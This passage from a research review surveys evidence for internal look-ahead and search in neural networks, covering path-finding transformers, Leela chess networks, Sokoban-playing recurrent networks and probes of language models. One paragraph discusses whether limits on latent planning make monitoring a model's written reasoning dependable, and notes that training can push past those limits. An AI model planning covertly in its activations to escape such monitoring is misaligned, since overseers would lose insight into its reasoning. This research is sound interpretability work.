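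Because progress slowed as training went on, Huang and colleagues estimated a maximum lookahead for each model. The estimates were 51, 82 and 235 for Pythia models with 410 million, 1.4 billion and 2.8 billion parameters, respectively. These are extrapolations from fitted curves, but they suggest that larger models can look further ahead when the training examples are suitable. Pretraining also helps. With equal computation, the 1.4-billion-parameter model reached a lookahead of 63 when it started from its pretrained weights and 23 when it started from random ones.

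### From graphs to ordinary language

Xu and colleagues regard star graphs as an especially clean case, so they take failure on them as informative about harder tasks. Frydenlund argues instead that the task is hard to learn because it is so minimal, and that it is a poor stand-in for planning or search in natural data. In one of his experiments, models could identify the first and last nodes of the branches but usually failed to learn which belonged to the same branch. This suggests that models have difficulty reconstructing a branch, not choosing one.

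Frydenlund has the better case about learning, since models that fail at the task succeed after small changes to the training examples. Ordinary text contains many easier cases, and its words have meanings that random node numbers lack. But it may contain few problems where looking far ahead helps. Huang and colleagues used artificial proofs partly because very large lookaheads are rare in real reasoning data. Training on ordinary text could therefore teach a language model to look a few steps ahead but do little to teach it to look further.

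There is some direct evidence that how far ahead a model plans depends on the task. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, compressed models' activations into short codes and measured how much information these shared with codes from later positions. On tasks that required looking far ahead, such as path-finding, activations from before the output carried information about tokens well beyond the next one. When only local grammar mattered, the information was concentrated near the next token. The models also kept some information about correct continuations that they didn't choose. A model would need this information to search, but its presence doesn't show that the model compares the continuations.

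Path-finding also differs from writing in that the prompt gives the goal. A network that traces back from node 8 uses a known target to choose an earlier step, which resembles backward planning, but a model choosing a rhyme must also come up with the target itself. Success on graphs therefore demonstrates only part of what latent planning requires.

Still, the skill can carry over to more natural text. Huang and colleagues tested their models on 11 language reasoning benchmarks, and those trained with gradually increasing difficulty did better than those trained without it. The largest gains were in multi-step deduction, including 14.3 percentage points for Qwen3-1.7B on one version of ProofWriter, which tests reasoning from stated facts and rules.

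Xu and colleagues argue that their ceiling supports monitoring written reasoning, because a model that can't plan deeply in its activations has to write its plans down. This is reasonable for the models they tested, but the ceiling depends on training that developers can change. Huang and colleagues exceeded it on a related task with a 0.6-billion-parameter model. Models stronger than GPT-5.4 have also appeared since March 2026, including OpenAI's partly looped Astra.

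## Look-ahead in a chess-playing network

Researchers built the path-finding puzzles to require look-ahead, whereas the developers of the chess engine Leela Chess Zero only wanted its network to play well. Jenner and colleagues found that the network looks ahead anyway, at least in some hard positions. Later studies of Leela networks have examined how far ahead they look, whether they compare different lines of play, and why one of them often finds the right move in its middle layers but then plays a different one.

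### The network and the puzzles

The full engine combines a neural network with a search program. The network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and the program uses these outputs to explore a tree of possible continuations. Jenner and colleagues left out the search program and studied only the network's policy, the probability it gives each legal move after a single forward pass. Without search, a bot that used only the policy of a slightly smaller Leela network was still rated above 2600 on the chess website Lichess, far better than most amateurs but below the best human players.

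The network has about 109 million parameters. Each of its 15 layers has 24 attention heads, which are separate attention calculations with their own queries, keys and values. Each square of the board can attend to all the others, unlike a word in a language model. The network calculates a move's score from just two of the final vectors, those for the square the piece leaves and the square where it lands. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network would also store future moves on the squares involved, so they looked for them there.

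Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles. Each puzzle is a position from a real game, has only one winning move, and comes with the best line of play. A "move" here is one turn by one player, so the player to move makes the first and third moves and the opponent makes the second. They kept a puzzle only if Leela gave each of the player's moves a probability of at least 50% and a much weaker network, with 390,000 parameters, gave each of them at most 10%. The weaker network also had to give the opponent's reply a high probability, which ensured that the line was more or less forced.

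About 22,500 puzzles remained. In 83% of them, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the player's first move, usually because the opponent captures a piece the player has sacrificed. In one example, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. If Leela looks ahead here, its activations at h4 should affect whether it plays the knight to g6.

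### Three lines of evidence

Jenner and colleagues tested this by activation patching. They altered the board in each puzzle, choosing a small change that made Leela abandon the winning move but hardly affected the weaker network.

In the early layers, the changed square mattered most because the network's representations of the two boards still differed little elsewhere. In the late layers, the most important square was the one where the first move lands, which the network uses to calculate that move's score. In the middle layers, the landing square of the third move became important. Patching that square's activations in layer 10 lowered the log odds of the right move by 1.88 on average.

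The log odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)), which is 0 when p is 50%. A drop of 1.88 lowers a move's probability from 50% to 13%, or from 90% to 58%. For comparison, Jenner and colleagues took the largest effect in each puzzle among the squares other than these three. It averaged 0.55, which would lower a move's probability from 50% to 37%. The comparison is demanding because the largest of about 60 effects will be fairly high by chance alone.

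They also studied how information gets from the third move's square to the first move's square. When they patched the network's 360 attention heads one at a time, a head called L12H12 had by far the largest effect on average. It has 4,096 attention weights, one for each pair of squares. In 29.8% of puzzles, the largest weight was the one with which the first move's landing square attends to the third move's. Setting that single weight to zero lowered the log odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, enough to take a move from 50% to 18%. Setting the other 4,095 to zero instead had a much smaller effect.

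Other heads appear to compute what a future move would achieve. Jenner and colleagues found 22 heads in which squares attend mainly to squares a knight's move away, along with 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. When the third move was made by one of these pieces, they blocked that piece's heads from carrying information out of the landing square, except to the square the piece would come from. In 60% of the puzzles with lines longer than three moves, this lowered the log odds by at least 1.5. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect. The network apparently uses information about what a piece could do from a square it has not yet reached.

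Finally, given the first move's landing square, their probe correctly predicted the third move's landing square 92% of the time after layer 12. The probe on the copy with random weights was right 15% of the time. Such high accuracy is possible only because the lines are nearly forced. If the opponent had several good replies, there would often be no single third move to predict.

These results are good evidence of look-ahead, but the mechanism is only partly understood. The effects were generally much weaker in puzzles where the first two moves land on different squares. In those puzzles, zeroing the key weight in L12H12 had less effect than zeroing all the others, so that head may be specialized for sacrifices.

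The puzzles are also a small and unusual sample, about 2.5% of the original set. Jenner and colleagues wanted positions where look-ahead was likely and where they knew which line to look for, so they dropped the puzzles Leela failed and those the weaker network solved easily. They don't claim that Leela looks ahead in every position, and their results don't show how often it does so in an ordinary game.

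### How far ahead the network looks

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the tests to the fifth and seventh moves, which are the player's own third and fourth. It grouped puzzles by which moves land on the same square, because the network handles these groups differently.

Patching the fifth move's landing square affected the choice of first move in most groups. The effect was strongest when the opponent had just captured the player's piece and the player's next move landed on a different square, and weakest when the player captured the piece that the opponent had just moved. Cruz found the same ordering for the third move and, less clearly, for the seventh. Head L12H12 also carried information from the fifth move's square back to the first in some groups. The network therefore seems to reuse the same mechanism at different distances,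 which would be surprising if it had memorized a separate pattern for each situation. Some groups were exceptions, however, and other heads mattered more in positions that didn't lead to checkmate.

The evidence is solid only up to the fifth move and is thin for the seventh. Patching the seventh move's square had a small effect, and the probe did only slightly better than one on a random network. Cruz concludes that the network processes information up to seven moves ahead, but that the seventh is probably near its limit.

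Accuracy on checkmate puzzles also falls as the mate gets further away. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested BT4, a newer Leela network that also has 15 layers but is wider. Without external search, BT4 solved 99.6% of puzzles with a checkmate in one, 97.0% in two, 89.0% in three, 77.6% in four and 70.7% in five. A mate in five ends on the ninth move, which is further ahead than Cruz could detect in the older network. BT4 may look further ahead, but it could also find many of these moves without foreseeing the mate, since a strong attacking move often looks promising for simpler reasons.

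### Whether the network searches

Jenner and colleagues followed only one line of play in each puzzle, so their results leave open whether the network searches. To find out, Cruz looked for puzzles where Leela gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 30% and assigned a high probability to one continuation after each. He also required, among other things, that the two lines have different important squares. Of about four million puzzles, 609 met all the requirements.

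Patching the third-move square of one line often raised the odds of the other line's first move. This would be expected if the network evaluated each first move partly by the moves that followed it, because disrupting one line's later moves would make the other line rate higher by comparison.

This means that the network can represent the futures of two candidate moves at once, but it is weaker evidence that the network compares them. The probabilities of all legal moves must add up to 100%, so lowering the score of one move raises the probability of the others. The two lines may not affect each other until this final step, when the network converts scores into probabilities. When both lines involved a sacrifice, L12H12 seemed to handle them independently, with no attention from one to the other.

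Lin and colleagues found a similar separation in BT4. They approximated its layers with features for concepts such as an enemy knight or a square that a bishop attacks. For each of the two most likely moves in a position, they listed the 100 features with the most influence on its probability. On average, 7% of the features on either list were on both. The overlap was 1.6% when the network strongly favored one move and 8.4% when it gave the two moves similar probabilities. In positions where it strongly favored one move, removing a feature changed later features on the same list by an average of 67%, but those on the other list by 2%. Part of this separation follows from the network's design, because it calculates each move's score from the squares where the move starts and ends.

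The network most likely scores several candidate moves in parallel, looks a short way ahead for at least some of them, and picks the one with the highest score. Under a loose reading of the definition, this is already search, because the network evaluates several continuations and chooses among them. The engine's search program does much more. It uses the results from one line to decide which to explore next, and it looks for the opponent's best reply to each move. Nobody has shown that a Leela network does either. These experiments could hardly have shown that it looks for the best reply, because the researchers deliberately chose puzzles in which each line had one expected reply. Cruz says he can't definitively tell true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

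The network's play also suggests that any search inside it is far from thorough. *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* (2025) notes that even an external search one move deep chooses better moves than a policy network alone. Lin and colleagues describe a position in which White can give checkmate in one move with the queen. A program that tried every legal move would find the checkmate, but BT4 gave it a probability of 28.8% and gave a pawn capture 35.8%.

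Lin and colleagues traced this mistake to White's pawn on g2, which has nothing to do with the checkmate. When they removed the pawn, the probability of the checkmate rose to 91.7%. Removing only the feature that detects the pawn had nearly the same effect. They concluded that the network overestimated the importance of defense. This is only one position, but a study of thousands of puzzles supports the same conclusion.

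### Correct moves that later layers override

*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025; revised 2026) examines which move the network studied by Jenner and colleagues would choose if it stopped early. The paper adapts the "logit lens" by switching off the contributions of all layers after a given one and applying the network's usual move-scoring step to what remains.

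When they had these early-stopping versions play one another, the rating rose from 351 with no layers to 993 after layer 5. It reached only 1,117 by layer 11, then climbed to 1,670 after layer 13 (the second to last, counting from 0) and 2,268 for the full network. Much of the playing strength therefore comes from the last few layers. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) reports a similar link between strength and depth in another chess network.

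In many puzzles, however, the network ranked the right move first in a middle layer but not in its final output. Sandmann and colleagues call these forgotten puzzles. Using nearly the same criteria for difficulty as Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 of them, compared with 23,601 that the network solved. They counted a puzzle as forgotten only if the network could carry out the rest of the winning line, giving more than 50% probability to each of the player's later moves when shown the position before it.

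The forgotten solutions are mostly aggressive. About 87% involve a sacrifice, and in 68% of cases the network replaces the solution with a quiet move. Nearly half end in checkmate. In 97% of forgotten puzzles, the network's own estimate of its winning chances is higher after the right move than after the move it chose.

A middle layer could hit on the right move by luck or by a simple rule, such as favoring checks. Sandmann and colleagues therefore repeated the look-ahead tests on the forgotten puzzles and got similar results, with somewhat smaller effects:

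- Patching the third move's landing square had an unusually large effect on the right move. By their criterion, look-ahead was present in 86% of the puzzles they could test.
- A probe predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles.
- Zeroing the key weight in L12H12 lowered the log odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles.

They also tested whether the middle-layer solution depended on look-ahead, using 2,068 puzzles where look-ahead was present and the right move was still the top choice at the second-to-last layer. Zeroing the L12H12 weight removed the right move from the top in 29.9% of these puzzles, compared with 9.8% when they zeroed all the other weights in that head. When they zeroed both the L12H12 weight and the corresponding weight in a second head, which partly does the same job, the figure rose to 44.4%.

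So in many forgotten puzzles, look-ahead produced the solution that later layers discarded. In the rest of those 2,068, the information may have traveled by other routes, as Sandmann and colleagues suggest, or the network may have found the move in a simpler way. Their statement that look-ahead "operates normally" in forgotten puzzles fairly describes the average but hasn't been established for each puzzle.

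These results also partly answer the objection that Jenner and colleagues studied only puzzles the network had solved, because the signs of look-ahead remain when it plays the wrong move. But the forgotten puzzles are a selected group too, since the right move had to be the top choice at some layer.

### A preference for safe play

Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the network discards some winning moves because it has learned to prefer safety, which would be sensible in most positions but wrong in the rare ones where a sacrifice wins. To measure this preference, they used the evaluation formulas of Stockfish 8, an older chess engine, which separately score things like king safety and threats. They calculated how much each layer's preferred moves would change these scores. The early and middle layers favored moves that created threats and exposed the opponent's king. The late layers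 gave more weight to protecting the network's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

To test whether this shift causes the mistakes, they used positions from ordinary games instead of puzzles to find the direction in the network's activations that most affected its preference for reducing the opponent's threats. Then they pushed the activations at layer 13 along that direction, against the shift. They chose the strength of the push on a general set of 10,000 puzzles, where the share solved rose from 88.6% to 92.5%. The network solved 519 puzzles it had failed before and failed 129 it had solved before. With the same setting, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles that were not in the general set. Pushing in random directions helped much less.

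This is good evidence that a preference for safe play contributes to the mistakes. It is less clear that steering simply uncovers a solution the network had already found. With the same steering, the network also solved 34.4% of the puzzles in the general set that it had not solved at *any* layer. In 98% of forgotten puzzles, the solution begins with a capture, a check or a sacrifice, so a stronger preference for such moves would raise the network's score even if it had calculated nothing.

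Sandmann and colleagues considered a version of this objection. They measured how closely each of Stockfish's concepts tracks captures, checks, sacrifices and quiet moves. Concepts that track these more closely did tend to work better for steering, but three of the four safety concepts worked better than this relationship predicts. They also steered the network at layer 2 and examined the puzzles that this recovered. About three quarters of the improvement in the right move's log odds appeared only in the final layer, so the early steering seems mainly to have weakened the override instead of helping the network find better moves. Both results support their explanation, though they don't identify the mechanism that carries out the override.

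The late layers are worth keeping, because the full network is about 600 rating points stronger than the version that stops after layer 13. Of the 23,601 puzzles that the full network solves, the shorter version ranks the right move first in only 77%. The last layer corrects many mistakes but introduces others.

### Learning from a search program

Another objection is that the network learned to imitate a planner, which might make its look-ahead less surprising than if it had learned chess another way. During training games, the engine's search program explores each position and visits promising moves more often than others. The network learns to predict each move's share of the visits. The version in these studies learned from searches that used an earlier network.

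The objection is right that a network can predict the result of a search better if it can anticipate what the search will find. But the training target contains only the visit shares for the present move, not the lines that the program explored, so the network never receives the third move as an answer to copy. Training must have led it to represent that move because doing so helped to predict the first.

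Imitation could also explain the forgotten puzzles, if training on the search program's output had led the network to play safe in similar positions. Sandmann and colleagues tested this by running the training search, with its original settings, on every forgotten puzzle. The search gave the right move 93.1% of its visits on average, and visited it more than any other move in 99.4% of puzzles. If these positions had come up in training, the training target would have favored the solution. They probably never came up, so the network applied a habit that had worked in the positions it had seen.

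The search program corrects most of these mistakes in actual play. The table shows how often the full engine plays the right move in forgotten puzzles, depending on how many positions it may examine. The last column gives the results when the engine takes its move probabilities from the second-to-last layer.

| Positions examined | Normal network | Second-to-last layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 0% | 43.7% |
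| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% |
| 32 | 78.3% | 86.4% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% |
| 800 | 97.8% | 98.6% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% |

When the engine examines only eight positions, it recovers more than half of the solutions that the network had dropped. A little explicit search therefore corrects many errors that the network's internal look-ahead does not prevent.

It is unclear how much of this carries over to other networks. Forgotten puzzles also appear in four other Leela networks, but Sandmann and colleagues tested the causes in only one. Jenner and colleagues warn that chess may favor look-ahead unusually strongly. Looking ahead would also help a network trained on search results in almost every difficult position, whereas a language model can predict most words without it.

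Sandmann and colleagues see a closer parallel in reasoning models, which developers train by sampling many chains of written reasoning and reinforcing the ones that reach a correct answer. Leela's training similarly reinforces the moves its search favors. But Leela's search can overcome the network's bias against a move by examining the positions that follow, while a reasoning model learns only from the chains it writes. If a bias makes the correct chain very unlikely, training will rarely reward it. Sandmann and colleagues therefore expect such overrides to be harder to correct in reasoning models, but they haven't tested this.

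## Plans inside a network that plays Sokoban

The chess studies didn't settle whether a network compares different lines of play. In a much smaller network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban, researchers have seen several routes form and have traced how one suppresses another. This is the strongest evidence so far for something like search in a trained network. However, this network runs its layers several times per move and carries its intermediate results over to the next move, which an ordinary transformer can't do.

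### The puzzle and the network

In Sokoban, the player moves around a grid of floor and wall squares and has to push every box onto a target. The player can push only one box at a time and can't pull. A box in a corner is therefore stuck for good, and a box in a corridor may block the way to another. One careless early push can make a level unsolvable, even if the player doesn't get stuck until much later. The levels in these studies have four boxes, four targets and a playable area of eight by eight squares.

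Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) introduced the network, DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*. They trained it by reinforcement learning, with rewards for putting boxes on targets and finishing the level and a small penalty for every step. They gave it no planning program and no model of the game's rules. After a billion steps of practice, it solved 99% of new levels. A rival design with a built-in component for simulating future moves solved 84%.

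The standard version has three layers. Each layer stores a set of numbers for every square of the board and updates them using the numbers at neighboring squares. Before each move, the network runs all three layers three times, and each run is called a tick. The top layer's output feeds into the bottom layer at the next tick, so the network performs nine layers of computation in sequence before every move.

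Guez and colleagues judged planning by behavior alone. In one test, they made trained networks stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level. The networks then solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels. One would expect this improvement if they used the time to plan, but the result doesn't show what happens inside them.

### What one forward pass means here

A forward pass ends when the network produces a move, so one pass of DRC includes all three ticks. In this respect DRC resembles a looped transformer. But DRC's stored numbers also carry over to the next move, so it can return results from its top layer to its first without writing them out, whereas an ordinary transformer would have to. A plan that takes four moves to form has been through 36 layers, compared with nine in a single pass. It therefore matters for each finding below whether the network needed one pass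 or several.

### A plan drawn on the board

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained a DRC network of their own and looked for two pieces of information about each square:

- whether the player will step onto the square again and, if so, from which direction
- whether a box will leave the square again and, if so, in which direction

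For each square, the player's steps and the box movements each have five possible values: the four directions and "never". The researchers trained probes that received only the 32 activations for one square in one layer. They scored the probes by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both false alarms and missed cases. In the second layer, the probes scored between 0.91 and 0.93 for each direction of box movement, and 0.82 or 0.83 for the player's steps.

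Probes given only the contents of the same square on the board scored 0 for three of the directions and at most 0.31 for the fourth. This is a weak baseline, since one square of the raw board contains almost no information about routes. But even probes given a three-by-three patch scored only about 0.4 for box movements, so the network had evidently computed the routes itself.

The network's plan resembles a map with arrows showing where each box should go more than it resembles a list of moves. It often doesn't specify which box to move first. When Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict the network's action a given number of steps ahead, the probes did only slightly better than probes trained on the raw board.

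The researchers decoded the arrows after every tick to follow a plan as it formed. Routes grew forward from boxes and backward from targets until they met. Several routes could grow during the same tick because the network updates all squares at once. Bush and colleagues therefore liken the process to a parallel search from both ends. Such a search is often efficient because the two halves can meet in the middle. Most planning programs in reinforcement learning search only forward.

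The network also revised its plans. In one level, the early arrows led a box into a corridor, where it would have cut the player off from another box and its target. Within a few ticks, the network replaced this route with a longer one. In another level, it first planned to send two boxes to the same target, then redirected the box that had an alternative. The researchers also changed the walls partway through some levels. When they blocked a planned route, the network found a new one in all five examples. When they opened a shortcut, it kept to the old route in two of five. The levels were hand-built and chosen as illustrations, so they show that the network can revise its plans but not how often it does.

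A more systematic test used levels with a trap. A box stands next to a target at the entrance to a corridor, and another box and target lie at the far end. Pushing the near box onto its target is tempting but blocks the corridor. When the corridor was two squares long, the network solved at least half of the levels without extra forward passes. To do so, it needed two extra passes when the corridor was ten squares long and three when it was 14, so avoiding the trap in the longest corridors typically took about four passes in total. This fits the idea that a route spreads back from the far end at limited speed.

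### Editing the plan

To test whether the network acts on these arrows, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the network normally takes, and a long one. They added the probe's direction for "never" to the activations along the short route, and an arrow toward the long route at its start. They counted an edit as successful if the network then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they made edits of similar size in random directions.

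| Layer edited | Player's route | Same, random edit | Box's route | Same, random edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Edits could also help the network. Without extra time, it solved none of a set of 200 trap levels, but it could solve such levels when the researchers added an arrow leading the player into the corridor. The added arrow could thus replace the computation the network would have needed to produce that part of the plan.

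These levels were simple. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) tested hard ones in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* and got more mixed results. They studied a DRC network with 1.29 million parameters. Their probe predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened. Editing a box's arrow changed the network's action as intended in 49.3% of cases. The figure rose to 82.5% when they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked. For the player's own route, the figures were only 7.1% and 20.7%.

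The figures are low partly because the network tended not to follow edits that would have got a box stuck. The player's planned route also matters only when the player isn't pushing a box, and the tests included many moments when it was. The plan for the boxes therefore seems to come first, with the player's steps filled in around it. Bush and colleagues probably had more success with the player's route because their levels left little else to decide.

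### How routes grow, stop and compete

The arrows show that routes form, but not how. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, explained much of the process by examining the 2024 network's weights, and found they didn't need probes. The network has 96 channels, each holding one number per square, and 59 of them represent paths. For example, a high value in a "box right" channel means that a box on that square will go right.

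They tested this by erasing what the path channels had stored from earlier steps, while letting the network recompute those channels from the current board. The share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%, while erasing 37 path channels chosen at random lowered it by 41.3%. So the plan is in the path channels, and the network depends heavily on work it did in earlier passes.

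The weights build a plan as follows:

1. When the network receives the board, it marks short path segments next to the boxes, the targets and the player.
2. Weights between neighboring squares extend the segments, forward from boxes and backward from targets. Separate, weaker weights turn corners, so the network prefers straight lines.
3. Walls and other obstacles contribute negative values, which stop a segment from growing into them. The weights that extend a route also carry these negative values back along it, so a route that hits an obstacle fades and another can replace it.
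4. Where routes leave a square in different directions, their channels suppress one another until only the strongest remains.

The last step is the most relevant to whether the network searches. In a level with two equally good routes for a box, down then right or right then down, both routes appeared in the network during the first pass. The network settled on one at the box's square only during the second pass. When the researchers removed the connections that let the two directions suppress each other, both routes stayed active.

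The account also led to a successful prediction. The network had trained only on 10-by-10 boards (including the outer walls), but strengthening the path-extending weights by a factor of 1.4 allowed it to solve a 40-by-40 level. The researchers found the same kinds of weights in four other networks they trained separately. They could not interpret 21 of the 96 channels, so the account is incomplete.

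### Waiting and walking in circles

The 2024 paper by Taufeeque and colleagues also explains why extra time helps. Having the network stand still for six steps raised the share of medium-difficulty levels it solved by 4.7%, and the decoded plans became longer and more accurate during the wait. In levels that the network solved only with the extra time, it pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early when it didn't wait. Performance dropped slightly after 16 steps of waiting.

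Early in a level, the network sometimes walks the player in a circle without touching a box, despite the penalty for every step. Forcing the network to wait for six steps removed about 75% of these early circles. In another test, the researchers replaced each circle with a wait of the same length. In at least 60% of levels, the network then followed the same path as before for at least the next 30 steps. Most of the circles therefore seem to give the network extra time to compute, although some may be accidents.

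### Is it search?

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues tentatively concluded that the network does not search. They found no sign that it assigned a value to each competing plan. The extra time it needed on a level also had little relation to the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine. The 2025 results weaken this conclusion because they show two routes active at once and a mechanism that chooses between them.

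I think this counts as search, though an unusual kind. The network generates several routes, weakens those that run into obstacles and keeps the strongest. But it chooses locally, square by square, without adding up the length of each route. It usually takes the shorter route only because it tends to connect a box to a target sooner. The researchers used this to make the network take the longer of two routes.

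The 2025 paper by Taufeeque and colleagues goes further and presents the network as a mesa-optimizer, the kind of internal optimizer that Hubinger and colleagues described in 2019. The argument is that path activations work somewhat like value estimates, in that targets raise them and obstacles lower them. However, the definition requires an explicitly represented objective. In this network, the aim of getting boxes to targets is spread over the weights that start, extend and stop routes, and the activations don't represent the penalty for a longer route. Whether the network qualifies depends on how strictly one reads "explicitly".

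### Whether a network needs to loop

A network can play Sokoban well without looping within a move. Guez and colleagues compared the standard network with one that has nine layers and runs them once per move. The nine-layer network learned more slowly but eventually solved 94% of medium-difficulty levels, compared with 91.5% for the standard network. But it still carried its stored numbers from move to move, so this doesn't show what a single pass can do on its own.

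Better evidence comes from networks with neither loops nor memory. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues trained one with nine blocks of layers. A probe predicted its box movements with an F1 of 84.5%, about as well as for DRC, and the plan improved from layer to layer in the first half of the network. Bush and colleagues found similar signs of planning in a network with 24 blocks, and could redirect the network by editing its plan. In two of the four examples they show, it had a working plan by the tenth block.

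So a single pass can produce a plan for many moves. But the network without loops in the 2024 study solved only 59.4% of medium-difficulty levels, compared with 76.6% for DRC, despite having more than twice as many parameters. It also can't improve a plan by waiting, because it starts again from the board at every step. Nobody has shown that routes compete in such a network as they do in DRC. Search has not been proven to require repeated computation, although the clearest case of it does depend on repeated computation.

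The game itself also helps, because the network's activations have the same layout as the board, and boxes and targets provide obvious places to start a route from either end. When Bush and colleagues trained a DRC network on a simplified Pac-Man, where ghosts chase the player through a maze, they found little sign of a route for the rest of the game. Their probes could recover only which squares the player would visit in the next 16 steps and, less clearly, in which directions.

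## Reading future words from a language model's activations

In the Sokoban networks, probes recovered a plan, and editing the plan changed the moves. Since 2023, several groups have also used a language model's activations to predict words it had not yet written, or general properties of the later text. Few of them tested whether the model uses this information, and researchers disagree about why the activations contain it.

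### From the next few words to the whole answer

In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) tried to recover upcoming text from a single activation vector in the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J. After "Madison Square Garden is located in", GPT-J writes "New York City". The vector at "in" must contain enough information to produce "New", and it might also contain information about "York".

Their best method used GPT-J itself as the decoder. They inserted the vector into a pass over an unrelated prompt, which they had optimized for this purpose, and let the model continue. This method predicted the token after next with just over 48% accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a baseline that used only how often tokens follow one another. Vectors from the middle layers worked best for this prediction, whereas the next token was easiest to read from the last layer.

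The 48% overstates how much information the vector contains about future words. The decoder also received the tokens in between, so it had already seen "New" when it predicted "York". Simple linear probes, which didn't receive those tokens, were right only about 25% of the time in the layer where the main method did best. Pal and colleagues also tested only positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly. Accuracy was 26% when GPT-J gave its next token a probability below 30%, and 95% when that probability was above 90%, so much of the success came from highly predictable text.

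In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained small probes to predict properties of a model's whole answer from its activations at the end of the prompt, before it had written anything. The probes predicted the length of the answer, the number of steps in a math solution, the animal that would appear in a story, and the option the model would choose after a short explanation. They also predicted whether an answer would be correct and whether the model's verdict on a factual claim would be right. All the probes beat chance, even on datasets they had not been trained on, though they were less accurate there.

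Dong and colleagues conclude that models plan part of their response as soon as they read the prompt. But a hard math problem takes more steps than an easy one, so a probe that detects difficulty can predict the number of steps even if the model has planned none of them. Testing the probe on a second dataset doesn't rule this out, because signs of difficulty carry over between datasets too.

They also applied the probes partway through the answers. Accuracy was high at first, fell in the middle and rose again near the end. They interpret this as the model outlining its answer, turning to local details and then returning to its plan. A simpler explanation is that the probes were trained on activations at the start, so they would fit later ones less well, and that by the end the written text reveals much of the answer.

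In *ParaScopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) tried to decode entire paragraphs from Llama 3.2 3B's activations at the preceding paragraph break. One method inserted the activations into a copy of the model with a blank prompt, and the other mapped them to a summary vector that a separate model could convert into sentences. The table shows how similar the decoded text was to the paragraph Llama actually wrote, on a scale where identical meanings score 1.

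| Source of the text | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Blank prompt, no activations | 0.20 |
| Activations inserted into a blank copy | 0.43 |
| First five tokens of the real paragraph | 0.50 |
| Activations mapped to a summary vector | 0.55 |
| New paragraph written from the full preceding text | 0.82 |

The activations at the break therefore provided about as much information as five tokens of the real paragraph, mostly about its subject. With the summary vector, 76% of the decoded paragraphs were at least in a related field, but only 3% shared a moderate amount of detail. Outlines of whole documents, decoded from the end of the prompt, were even vaguer. The subject of these outlines is weak evidence of a plan, because the prompt usually reveals it.

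Pochinkov and colleagues found little information about the next paragraph's topic in Gemma 2 9B's activations until the paragraph break. They used pairs of paragraphs on unrelated topics, such as blockchain followed by Mayan architecture. Text decoded from activations at tokens shortly before the break had an average similarity of 0.12 to the second paragraph, compared with 0.48 at the break itself. They concluded that the model is fairly myopic and concentrates on the paragraph it is writing.

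### How far ahead in ordinary text

Probes can predict individual words only a few tokens ahead. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) trained linear probes on the activations of three models, using a broad collection of text called the Pile. A probe succeeded if the right token was among its top five guesses. Accuracy still fell steadily with distance, and eight tokens ahead it was no better than guessing the most common tokens.

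*How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) ran a similar test on written reasoning and found top-five accuracy above 50% only for the next two tokens. Probes predicted tokens further ahead on tasks such as computing parity, where the reasoning follows a fixed pattern. Such patterns make later tokens easier to predict, so this result is weak evidence of planning, as with Hanna and Ameisen's model that counts in even numbers.

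In September 2025, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found a similar pattern in small models by measuring the information shared between compressed activations. On sentences from an artificial grammar, activations before the output shared less information with later positions as the distance grew, falling to about a fifth of the initial value within ten tokens. In path-finding, those activations shared more information with the second node between start and goal than with the first, as expected if the model worked back from the goal.

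Ustaomeroglu and colleagues also compared a correct path that the model did not choose with a decoy path. On short paths, the earlier activations shared 7.6 times as much information with the unused correct path as with the decoy. On paths two nodes longer, the ratio was only 1.45, and the model solved 60% of the problems, compared with 92% on the short paths. Any encoding of alternatives therefore weakened as the task became harder. The researchers use these measurements only to compare cases, not as direct measures of planning.

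### Preparation or by-product

*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) proposed two explanations for why activations contain information about later tokens. In pre-caching, the model computes something useful only for predicting later tokens. In the breadcrumbs account, it computes what helps predict the next token, and this happens to help predict later ones too.

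The difference lies in what training rewards. A language model learns from its prediction errors at every position in a text. An error at position 50 changes the computation at that position, but also the computation at earlier positions that it attended to. If ℓⱼ is the error at position j and θᵢ stands for the weights as used at position i, the total training signal is

Σᵢ Σⱼ≥ᵢ ∇θᵢ ℓⱼ

Through the terms with j > i, training adjusts the computation at one position to improve predictions at later ones. Wu and colleagues removed these terms, so that training adjusted the computation at each position only to improve its own prediction. A model trained in this "myopic" way can still attend to earlier positions, but training doesn't make the computation there more useful to later ones. The "myopia gap" is how much worse this model's predictions are than an ordinary model's, and it measures how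 much pre-caching helps.

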